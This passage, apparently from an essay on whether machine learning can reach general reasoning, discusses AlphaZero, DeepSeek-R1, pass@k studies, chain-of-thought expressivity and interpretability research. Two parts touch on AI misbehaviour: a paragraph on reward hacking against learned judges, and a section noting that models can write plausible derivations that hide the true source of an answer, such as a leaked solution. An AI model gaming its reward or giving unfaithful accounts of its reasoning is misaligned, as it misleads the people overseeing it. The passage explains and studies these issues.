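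J(w) = E over x from D [ E over y from π_w(· | x) [ r(x, y) ] ].

Here x is a problem from a collection D, and y is the model's answer. π_w(· | x) gives the probability of each possible answer when the model's weights are w. The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each E is an average, so J is the share of attempts that succeed. If D has two problems, and the model solves one in 25% of its attempts and the other in 75%, J is 0.5.

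A reward scores the output a learner produced but, unlike a label on a photograph, doesn't give the correct one, so the learner has to find good outputs itself. During training, a program collects the learner's attempts and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded ones more probable and the others less so.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the classic demonstration of how far a score alone can take a learner. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, of shogi (Japanese chess) or of Go, and no human games at all. Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search procedure then plays out many possible continuations and returns a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game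 ends, when the rules give the result z as −1, 0 or +1. Training reduces

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖w‖².

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 for a side that won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term has the same form as the next-word loss and pulls the network's first guesses towards what the search found. The third only discourages very large weights. In this formula, z and π take the place of the labels in the truck example, and AlphaZero generates both by playing.

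AlphaZero started from random play. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games, it was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program whose evaluation rules human experts had helped to write. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also independently found the twelve openings that human players use most.

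AlphaZero is a clear counterexample to P2 if labels have to come from people. It is much weaker evidence against P4, the premise that progress of this kind never adds up to general reasoning. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Board games also have perfect simulators and scoring that cannot be manipulated, which most human occupations lack.

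### Reasoning trained on checked answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same idea to a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a next-word predictor with 671 billion weights, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). DeepSeek supplied no examples of good reasoning. A program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one or its code passed test cases, and a second reward encouraged it to put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections.

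The model made 16 attempts at each question. If 4 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. The training program subtracts the average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. It then uses these values to adjust the model's weights. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding before training has improved it.

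On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% before this training to 77.9% after it. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, it reached 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the average score as 71.0%, which comes from an earlier version of the results. The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternatives, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent.

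R1-Zero is a less clear case against P2 than AlphaZero, because its training used an answer key for the mathematics problems, which is a set of labels. But the key contained only the final answers, and nobody showed the model the steps leading to them, which are what one would call reasoning.

### Practice problems from the model itself

A model can also supply the problems it trains on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine reasoning, describes the procedure in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A company asks its model to invent more tasks of a given kind and solve them. A reliable checker rejects the wrong solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to the right ones. Repeating this cycle can produce millions of tasks.

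A model can learn from its own answers wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a program can multiply 101 by 113 and give the model the product, 11,413, to factor. The model has to search for the factors, but checking its answer takes only one multiplication. The checker adds information by identifying which answers are correct. Without it, the model would train on its mistakes as readily as on its successes.

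The foundation believes that leading models have practised in this way on tasks like those in its own earlier tests, whether or not their makers intended it. Its evidence is that the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numerical codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the codes. This is good evidence that the model's training included such tasks, but it doesn't show whether a model invented them.

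By 2026 training on checked answers had become a standard part of building a leading model, and the October 2026 edition of Xiao and Zhu's textbook covers it in a chapter on reasoning. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex are among the main products. The scarce inputs are now knowledge of a field and checkers for it, rather than people to label examples. According to the foundation, companies spend heavily on gathering that knowledge and on building checkers, such as the software environments in which coding models practise.

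### New abilities or old ones made reliable

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% may mean that training gave the model new abilities, or that it made the model do reliably what it could already do on a lucky attempt. Yue and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a measure called pass@k, in which a model attempts a problem k times and passes if at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the choice of k affects the result.

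| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores far higher when each model gets one attempt. With 128 attempts the base model scores higher, because training has made correct answers to A more consistent but eliminated the rare successes on B.

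Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up and passed them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

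Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model that tries hundreds of times may hit a numerical answer by chance. So the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions they examined, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because a solution must pass every test case.

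Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced the "aha moment", the sudden reconsideration that DeepSeek had presented as a product of reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that the base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

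By contrast, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had concluded a month before Yue and colleagues that such training is "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement". The two papers disagree partly about the same systems, because Yue and colleagues tested models that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had released. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders training tasks, usually from easy to hard. It is a natural approach to try because a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and training on easier problems first can enable it to solve some of the harder ones.

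AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create an ability. It began with random moves and came to beat Stockfish, though no realistic number of random games would include such a win. One likely reason for the difference is that AlphaZero's opponent was always about as strong as AlphaZero, so it never ran out of games that it could either win or lose. A fixed list of mathematics problems does not adjust to a model's ability in this way. Yue and colleagues also suggest that there are too many possible texts for present methods to explore well, and that models may need to act in an environment over many turns. They left open whether much more training would change the result, and their main experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion weights, far smaller than DeepSeek's. They found that a small model does gain new abilities when it trains on reasoning written by a stronger one.

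The distinction also becomes less important in long tasks. If a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about one attempt in a million, and pass@128 will be practically zero. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will finish 36% of its attempts. A business that needed the job done would call this a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

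The finding of Yue and colleagues is convincing for the models they tested. It would support P4 if it also held for the largest systems, because a limit set by the base model would be set largely by human text. But it does not support P2, since the base models got their abilities mainly from unlabelled text.

### A score in place of a label

The part of P2 that survives is the claim that machine learning advances only where something can score the attempts. The score may come from the rest of a sentence, the rules of a game, an answer key or a set of software tests. Siegel values labels because they let a builder keep the better of two truck classifiers, and the same reason applies to all these sources of scores.

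The revised premise is much weaker than the original. The rules of chess can score any number of games, unlike ten thousand labels that apply only to one collection of photographs. Training can also improve abilities that the score doesn't measure. GPT-2's training scored only its predictions of the next word, yet the model became better at translation and reading comprehension, and OpenAI needed labelled tests only to measure that improvement afterwards. P3, the premise that machines learn only pattern recognition, now needs separate support for each kind of learning.

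In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation takes a stricter view, arguing that reasoning models can automate work in a field only when the base model knows enough about the field and the field provides an exact measure of correctness. The foundation presents these conditions as known limits of current systems, which it thinks still depend on training for particular tasks, though they now train on chains of reasoning instead of answers. It considers this very different from human reasoning, which it says is not bound by knowledge of a domain.

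The contrast with people seems overdrawn. An intelligent person with no medical training can't diagnose a rare disease by reasoning, and a newcomer to tax law will miss most of what matters in a contract. People do better, according to the foundation, at making sense of small unfamiliar puzzles that need almost no background knowledge. The second condition has more force. DeepSeek reported its big gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* also predicts that machines will surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, and that they may make slow progress elsewhere.

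### Who poses the problem

Roitblat's idea of an "anthropogenic debt" puts people at the centre of machine learning. He would say that the search for a score misses most of what they contribute. He lists 17 things that people supply to a language model, including the measures of progress, the selection of problems and the prompt, and only one that the machine supplies, gradient descent.

The argument rests on a distinction from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a known starting point, a fixed set of moves and a definite test for a solution. Many natural problems have none of these. Roitblat's examples are whether Venice should raise its buildings or put barriers at the entrance to the lagoon, and whether climate policy should remove carbon or prevent its release. Much of the work is deciding what the problem is. Roitblat argues that when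 AI appears to solve such a problem, a person has usually first turned it into a well-structured one.

Roitblat adds a class that he calls insight problems. One example starts with a chequered board of 64 squares that has had two opposite corners, both red, cut off, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One can try millions of arrangements, or notice that every domino covers one red and one black square. The board now has 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so no arrangement will work. Roitblat holds that present models can repeat such an insight if someone has published it but can't find one for a problem with no known answer. The new mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is strong evidence against the second part of that claim.

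The two lists are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they compare everything people do in designing a system with the rule by which it learns, and leave out what the system does once trained. Counted the same way, evolution, parents and schools supply nearly everything to a child, and the child only adjusts some synapses. DeepSeek's engineers wrote the reward for R1-Zero, and the model developed a habit of checking its work without their programming it. A model that invents its own practice tasks also selects some of the problems, though people still choose the field and build the checker.

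Roitblat's point about ill-structured problems is stronger, and it leads to the same limit as the foundation's second condition. If nobody can say what would count as a solution, no program can score an attempt. But people face this difficulty too. Roitblat says there is no definitive way to tell whether an attempt to solve such a problem has worked.

### Tasks that no program can check

Developers have tried to make up for the missing score by training a second network to judge answers. DeepSeek did this for R1, the successor to R1-Zero. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it performed weakly at writing. To train the judge of helpfulness, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of replies to questions that don't call for step-by-step reasoning. An existing model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the replies in each pair four times, and DeepSeek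 kept only the clear preferences, so most of the labels for this judge came from a machine. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended replies, rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the final stage of reinforcement learning, which combined these judgements with further training on checked answers. A language model also judges the replies in AlpacaEval and similar tests, so part of the gain may reflect preferences common to language models.

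A learned judge is accurate on answers like those it has seen, but reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong. If the judge slightly overrates long, confident replies, the model will drift further towards them the longer training lasts. This is called reward hacking. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because more steps might have led to reward hacking. It still relied on human annotation for some tasks without a dependable score, and it described large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

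A later paper, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), reports that the RLMT method extended this kind of training to open-ended tasks without checkable answers and showed promise for building better chat models. The paper criticises RLMT for leaving training unstable and proposes ways to stabilise it on a mixture of mathematics, general reasoning and everyday requests. By October 2026, Xiao and Zhu's textbook had sections on better learned judges, preference data that models generate automatically, and process supervision, which scores the individual steps of an answer as well as its conclusion. These methods replace an exact score with an approximate one, which is enough to improve a chatbot's replies. It is less clear that an approximate score can take a model well beyond the best human judges of an essay or a policy, because the learned judge would have to recognise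 work better than any it had learned from.

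## Pattern recognition and reasoning, and where the line can be drawn

According to P3, a machine learns only pattern recognition, and pattern recognition is useless on new tasks. Testing the first claim requires a definition of reasoning that distinguishes it from pattern recognition. As with P1, reasoning can be defined by behaviour or by the process that produces the behaviour.

One way to distinguish pattern recognition from reasoning is by behaviour. A pattern recogniser does well on cases close to its training examples and worse on those further away, while a reasoner handles any case governed by the same rules, however unfamiliar it looks. Another way is by process. A pattern recogniser goes straight from the case to an answer that fitted similar cases, while a reasoner works out intermediate results, each from the ones before it, until one answers the question.

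Pattern recognition and reasoning can mix. Many schoolchildren remember that 7 × 8 is 56. Most don't remember 17 × 8, but they can work it out by adding 80 and 56 to get 136. A child who does this is reasoning, even though they recall the result of every step. A process can therefore be recognition at each step and reasoning as a whole, and P3 does not specify whether it describes the steps or the whole process.

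### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose behaviour suggests reasoning but whose process does not. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. Programmers record every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

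The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for the whole hour. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, though that process needn't be a human one. (John Searle's better-known Chinese room concerns understanding rather than intelligence.) A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

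Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. P3 is about machines that people actually build, and they can't work this way. Block considers a rough estimate that assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 sentences in an hour. That gives 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Memorization also can't explain success at much simpler tasks, such as adding two 20-digit numbers. There are 9 × 10^19 numbers with 20 digits, which makes about 8 × 10^39 pairs. A large language model trains on roughly 10^13 tokens. Even if every token were a complete worked addition problem, the training data would contain only about one pair in 10^27, so a system that solved a hundred random problems correctly could not have remembered the answers. A system that gave the answer to the nearest problem in its memory would typically get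 about the first seven digits right and the rest only by luck.

Column addition, on the other hand, needs very little memory. Each column involves two digits and a possible carry, so a table of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries covers every case, and someone who applies it 20 times from right to left can add any of the 10^40 pairs. A system that succeeds on a problem space of this size must have some way to combine what it has stored, but counting the possible problems isn't enough to identify the method.

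### What one pass can compute, and what writing adds

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, and other neurons process the information at each position. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. A longer prompt adds positions to process, but the number of layers stays the same.

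Earlier work had shown that one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if they may grow polynomially with the input and contain gates that take a majority vote. Adding two long numbers is in TC0, because a circuit can work out all the carries in parallel. Tasks in which each step needs the result of the previous one often seem to lie outside it. Examples are following a device through a long series of states and finding out whether any route connects two points in a network of one-way streets. (The proofs assume some widely believed conjectures about the limits of such circuits.)

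A chain of thought removes much of this restriction, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much expressive power this adds for an input of length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with working memory of about log n |
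| About n | At least everything that a device with a fixed number of states can decide |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly what a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one step per token. The tokens record what the machine has done so far, and attention retrieves the information needed for the next step. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably take too much computation in practice.

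In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied what a trained transformer can do without its chain of thought. In one task, the input lists up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, and the model must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order. Small transformers that had learned to write down the running result after every step solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance, one in 60, when the researchers erased what they had written. Transformers trained to answer at once solved only short lists, though deeper ones could solve longer lists.

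A neural network performs a fixed number of steps in one pass, but a model that writes out its steps can take as many as the problem needs. People sometimes argue that neural networks cannot reason because their number of steps is fixed, but this argument does not apply to such a model.

### How predicting the next word can teach steps

Computing power does not explain why a network trained to predict the next token would learn to reason. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) offer an explanation in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They place pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning at two ends of a spectrum, and a model's position on it depends on how much of the preceding text one needs to predict the next token.

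Suppose the last c tokens are always enough to predict the next one. The possible texts then form paths through a de Bruijn graph, which has a dot for every possible run of c tokens and an arrow wherever adding one token turns one run into another. If c is 2 and the text so far ends in "ab", adding "a" leads from "ab" to "ba". A worked solution is a path from a problem to an answer, and different solutions share many arrows. A model that has learned the arrows can follow paths that were never in its training data.

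Nadgir and colleagues prove that a graph can have far fewer arrows than paths. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and c = 3, their formulas guarantee a graph with at most 3.2 million arrows but more than 10^39 paths. A path is covered when every arrow on it appears in some example. The expected number of random examples needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all paths is at most the number of arrows divided by ε, so about 64 million examples would cover 95% of them. Short examples are enough, because paths of at most 7 steps together use every arrow, while the longest path has at least 141 steps. The 200-entry table for column addition can be small for the same reason.

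Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows, and some reproduced over 95% of the paths after training on about one in 10^11 of them.

Real problems often lack this property, but a solver can create it by writing down a state, a summary that lets it continue without referring to the earlier steps. In algebra, the current equation is a state. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned to write the new equation after every operation. After "subtract 10 from both sides", for example, it wrote −4(2x + 13) = −132, and it continued this way to x = 10. A second version learned to list the operations without the equations, and a third learned to give only the answer.

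| What the model learned to write | Accuracy | Right answers with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation and the resulting equation | 0.973 | None |
| Operations only | 0.587 | 16.6% |
| The answer only | 0.564 | Not applicable |

Listing only the operations therefore helped very little. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that this version recognised patterns in the whole problem and made little use of its own steps. A similar difference appeared in stories about where people believe an object is. A model that kept a full record of everyone's beliefs scored 0.866, while one that retold the story and noted only each change scored 0.438.

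Writing states also made the equation solver fragile. The researchers sometimes replaced its next operation with a random one that left the solution unchanged but had to be undone. When they did this with probability 0.3, the model that wrote states solved 190 problems, while the one that listed only operations solved 428. The model that wrote states tended to carry an error in one equation into all the later ones.

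Larger reasoning models appear to work partly this way. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the problem and their most recent tokens, in a window about a tenth as long as an average chain of thought. Both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 80% on the harder MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger 80%.

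This account of how imitating text can produce reasoning is convincing, but it also partly supports the sceptics. When the researchers disguised the same graphs with a code that changed from one block of tokens to the next, the transformers did not learn the simple structure underneath. They needed many more examples, in proportion to the number of arrows in the disguised version. On this evidence, next-word training teaches reasoning well when the text shows the intermediate states, as a good textbook does, and much less well when it hides them.

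Each arrow is also a small act of pattern recognition, like the child's memory of 7 × 8. P3 may therefore be true of single steps, but it is false of whole solutions, because a model can combine familiar steps into a solution that, as a whole, resembles no training example.

### People match patterns too

Critics often take a model's failure on a reworded problem as proof that it merely matches patterns, and assume that people reason differently. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption with 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. They gave 142 people 55 problems each and tested 46 language models on the same material. One problem says that the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asks whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Another says that a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around,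 then asks whether the painting is now north or south of him. A person who applied an abstract model of heat or compass directions would do equally well if the soup were replaced with coffee or the painting with a city.

People got 71% right, and the irrelevant details strongly affected their answers. In a follow-up with closely matched problems, 79% recognised that coffee on the table gets colder after Ali turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the same answer for stew. Inattention does not explain the errors well, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problems again, and some defended them in writing.

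The models found the same kinds of problem hard as people did. Gemma-4-12b scored only 61%, but its scores across problem categories had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) both scored higher than the human participants, but their errors were less like people's.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, which move information between positions. They copied one head's activity from a run on an altered problem into a run on the original and measured the change in the answer. Some heads had the most effect when the alteration changed the logic, such as "north" to "south", and others when it changed only the content, such as "painting" to "mountain". Switching off the content-sensitive heads greatly reduced the models' resemblance to people, while switching off the logic-sensitive ones reduced it less than switching off heads at random.

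None of this shows what happens in a human brain, and some of the "wrong" answers are reasonable. Someone who hears about stew and a stove may assume the speaker mentions the stove because it is heating the stew. But if pattern matching ruled out general reasoning, everyday human thought would not count as general reasoning either. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can notice such an error and reason abstractly. They point out that people often need diagrams, or pen and paper, to do so reliably, which is similar to a transformer's need for a chain of thought.

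### Procedures and shortcuts inside networks

Researchers can record and change every number inside a trained network, so they can study directly how it reaches its answers. The most complete example is a network that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 30 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it got nearly all the other pairs right.

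The researchers worked out the procedure from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with a standard identity,

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb),

and a matching one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. A single value of k would give some wrong answers almost as high a score, so the network uses five values and adds the results. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies made the network slightly better.

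This is a general procedure, and training produced it from examples alone. Other researchers have since found related procedures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network learned modular addition from pictures with the same kind of trigonometry. Multiplication had seemed messier, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong method of analysis. The network turns multiplication into addition by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When a network seems to lack a procedure, the analysis may therefore have missed it.

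In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They gave the model each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. On new games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another copy without the games that begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time in tests on move sequences it had never seen.

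Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, small classifiers meant to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The best set of probes misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that a probe read one disc as the opposite colour, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", which a much simpler probe can read. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found support for the result in seven kinds of language model.

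Some later work is less favourable. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that one can predict much of an Othello board from the list of moves without working out any flips. It compares the probes with baselines of this kind and concludes that the claim that the network learned the board holds most strongly for the "mine" and "yours" encoding. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that in other networks trained on board games, the board a probe reads has only a weak causal link to the move the network predicts.

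Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is fragile, especially where different positions allow the same next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to the training, which directly rewards only distinctions that affect the next move. In 2025, Vafa's group reported a similar failure in a network that predicted planets' orbits accurately. When they trained it further to predict forces, it did not produce Newton's law of gravity. A network can evidently learn enough about the source of its data to predict well without learning everything a person would call the rules.

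Both examples come from small networks that each perform one task, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have reproduced "Austin" from similar sentences, or it could have first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore taken two steps within a single pass, although a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active. They caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

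Arithmetic in language models looks much more like a collection of shortcuts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models do sums such as 226 − 68 in one pass. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers, and the researchers could classify 91% of the most important neurons as simple rules. One neuron makes every answer between 150 and 180 more likely when the result lies in that range. Several such rules can together pick out one number. If a second rule made answers ending in 8 more likely, and a third did the same for answers between 145 and 165, only 158 would fit all three. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both memorisation and a robust algorithm.

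The difference from the clock network probably comes from training. Nanda and colleagues trained a network only on addition, for thousands of rounds, with a penalty on large weights that eventually removed the memorised answers. Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and overlapping rules work well enough for the numbers up to 1,000 that Nikankin and colleagues tested. The same rules would not work for adding 20-digit numbers in one pass. A model that wrote out the addition column by column would need the rules only for single digits, and could add long numbers correctly even though no single pass contained a general procedure for addition.

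Training can therefore produce more than pattern recognition. "Only pattern recognition" is still a fair description of much of what a language model does in a single pass, and perhaps of much everyday human thinking.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A chain of thought seems to show how a model reached its answer, but it could be a plausible story rather than the calculation that produced the answer. A study by He and colleagues tested how much open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, depend on their chains of thought in competition mathematics. Erasing a finished chain just before the model gave its answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them.

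Shuffling whole sentences in a chain did not reduce accuracy, because by that stage the model no longer has to follow the argument and only has to read off a result. When the model had only the beginning of a chain, its accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

A model can need its chain even if the chain is not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. He and colleagues note that their theorems do not require a chain to be faithful, or even readable. They cite studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which found that chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer. For example, if a prompt accidentally reveals the solution to a problem, a model could copy it and still write a plausible derivation that never mentions where the solution came from. The equation solver that listed only operations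 sometimes reached the right answer after steps that did not lead to it.

How faithful a chain of thought is probably depends on the task. When one pass is enough, as with the capital of Texas, the model may have the answer before it writes anything, and the chain may not affect it. When a problem needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the chain has to carry the intermediate results, though a reader might still misunderstand them. Changing a step and checking whether the rest follows is a better test than reading the chain. Nadgir and colleagues tried this on the equation solver that wrote down every state. When they inserted an equation from a different problem, the solver tended to simplify the new equation correctly, regardless of its earlier work.

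## New tasks and the claim that machines are clueless on them

P3 also holds that what machines learn is useless on new tasks. Sceptics differ in how strongly they put this. Erik Larson, in Mind Matters' *The Fiction of Generalizable AI*, writes that systems that truly generalise "to date, have not materialized". Gary Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, says that machine learning is "lousy at outliers" and often produces absurd answers in unusual circumstances. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) is milder still. It illustrates the brittleness Mitchell described with a road-sign recogniser that mistakes a stop sign with masking tape on it for a speed limit sign.

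Someone who calls machines clueless on new tasks could mean that they always fail, that they do worse than people, or that they need more examples than people. Different evidence would refute each claim.

A single success refutes the claim that machines always fail on new tasks, if the task really was new and the answer was too unlikely to be a lucky guess. The Othello network that made legal moves in games with an opening that was not in its training data is a modest counterexample, and the new mathematics of 2026 is a much better one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail in ways that look silly, but such failures would not make the claim true.

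To test whether machines do worse than people, researchers have to give both the same unfamiliar tasks and the same information. If machines matched people across a fair sample of new tasks, the claim would be false. The result depends on which people take part. A machine might beat the average person but not the best, and a superintelligence has to beat the best. The result also depends on the tasks, since the claim could hold for household chores but not for algebra.

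The claim that machines need more examples than people is about the speed of learning. A machine would refute it by matching a person's skill after seeing no more examples than the person did and starting with no more knowledge of the task. Some older evidence supports the claim. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a test in which people with fewer than ten examples learned to recognise new objects faster than the strongest image networks. But a machine that learns slowly can still become very skilled. AlphaZero played far more games than any person could, and became better at chess than every human player. The need for many examples matters most when nobody can supply them, as in the first weeks of an unknown disease.

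P3 depends on the claim that machines always fail on new tasks, because learning that works on some of them is not useless. A weaker claim would be enough for P4. If machines always did worse than the best people on new tasks, they would never become superintelligent, even if they often succeeded.

### Hume's problem

Some theoretical arguments seem to show that no learner can be trusted beyond its data. The oldest is David Hume's problem of induction, published in 1739, which concerns people. Henderson reconstructs it in *The Problem of Induction* with Hume's example of bread. Someone has been nourished by all the bread of a certain appearance they have eaten, and concludes that the next loaf that looks the same will nourish them too. This assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, an assumption philosophers call the Uniformity Principle.

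Hume asked what could justify this assumption. Pure reasoning can't, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience can't either, because anyone who argues that nature will stay uniform because it has been so far already assumes that the future resembles the past. Hume concluded that people expect bread to nourish them because of custom, or habit, rather than an argument.

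This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. If it showed that a neural network was clueless about its next photograph, it would also show that people were clueless about their next meal.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which are mathematical results related to Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to label all eight.

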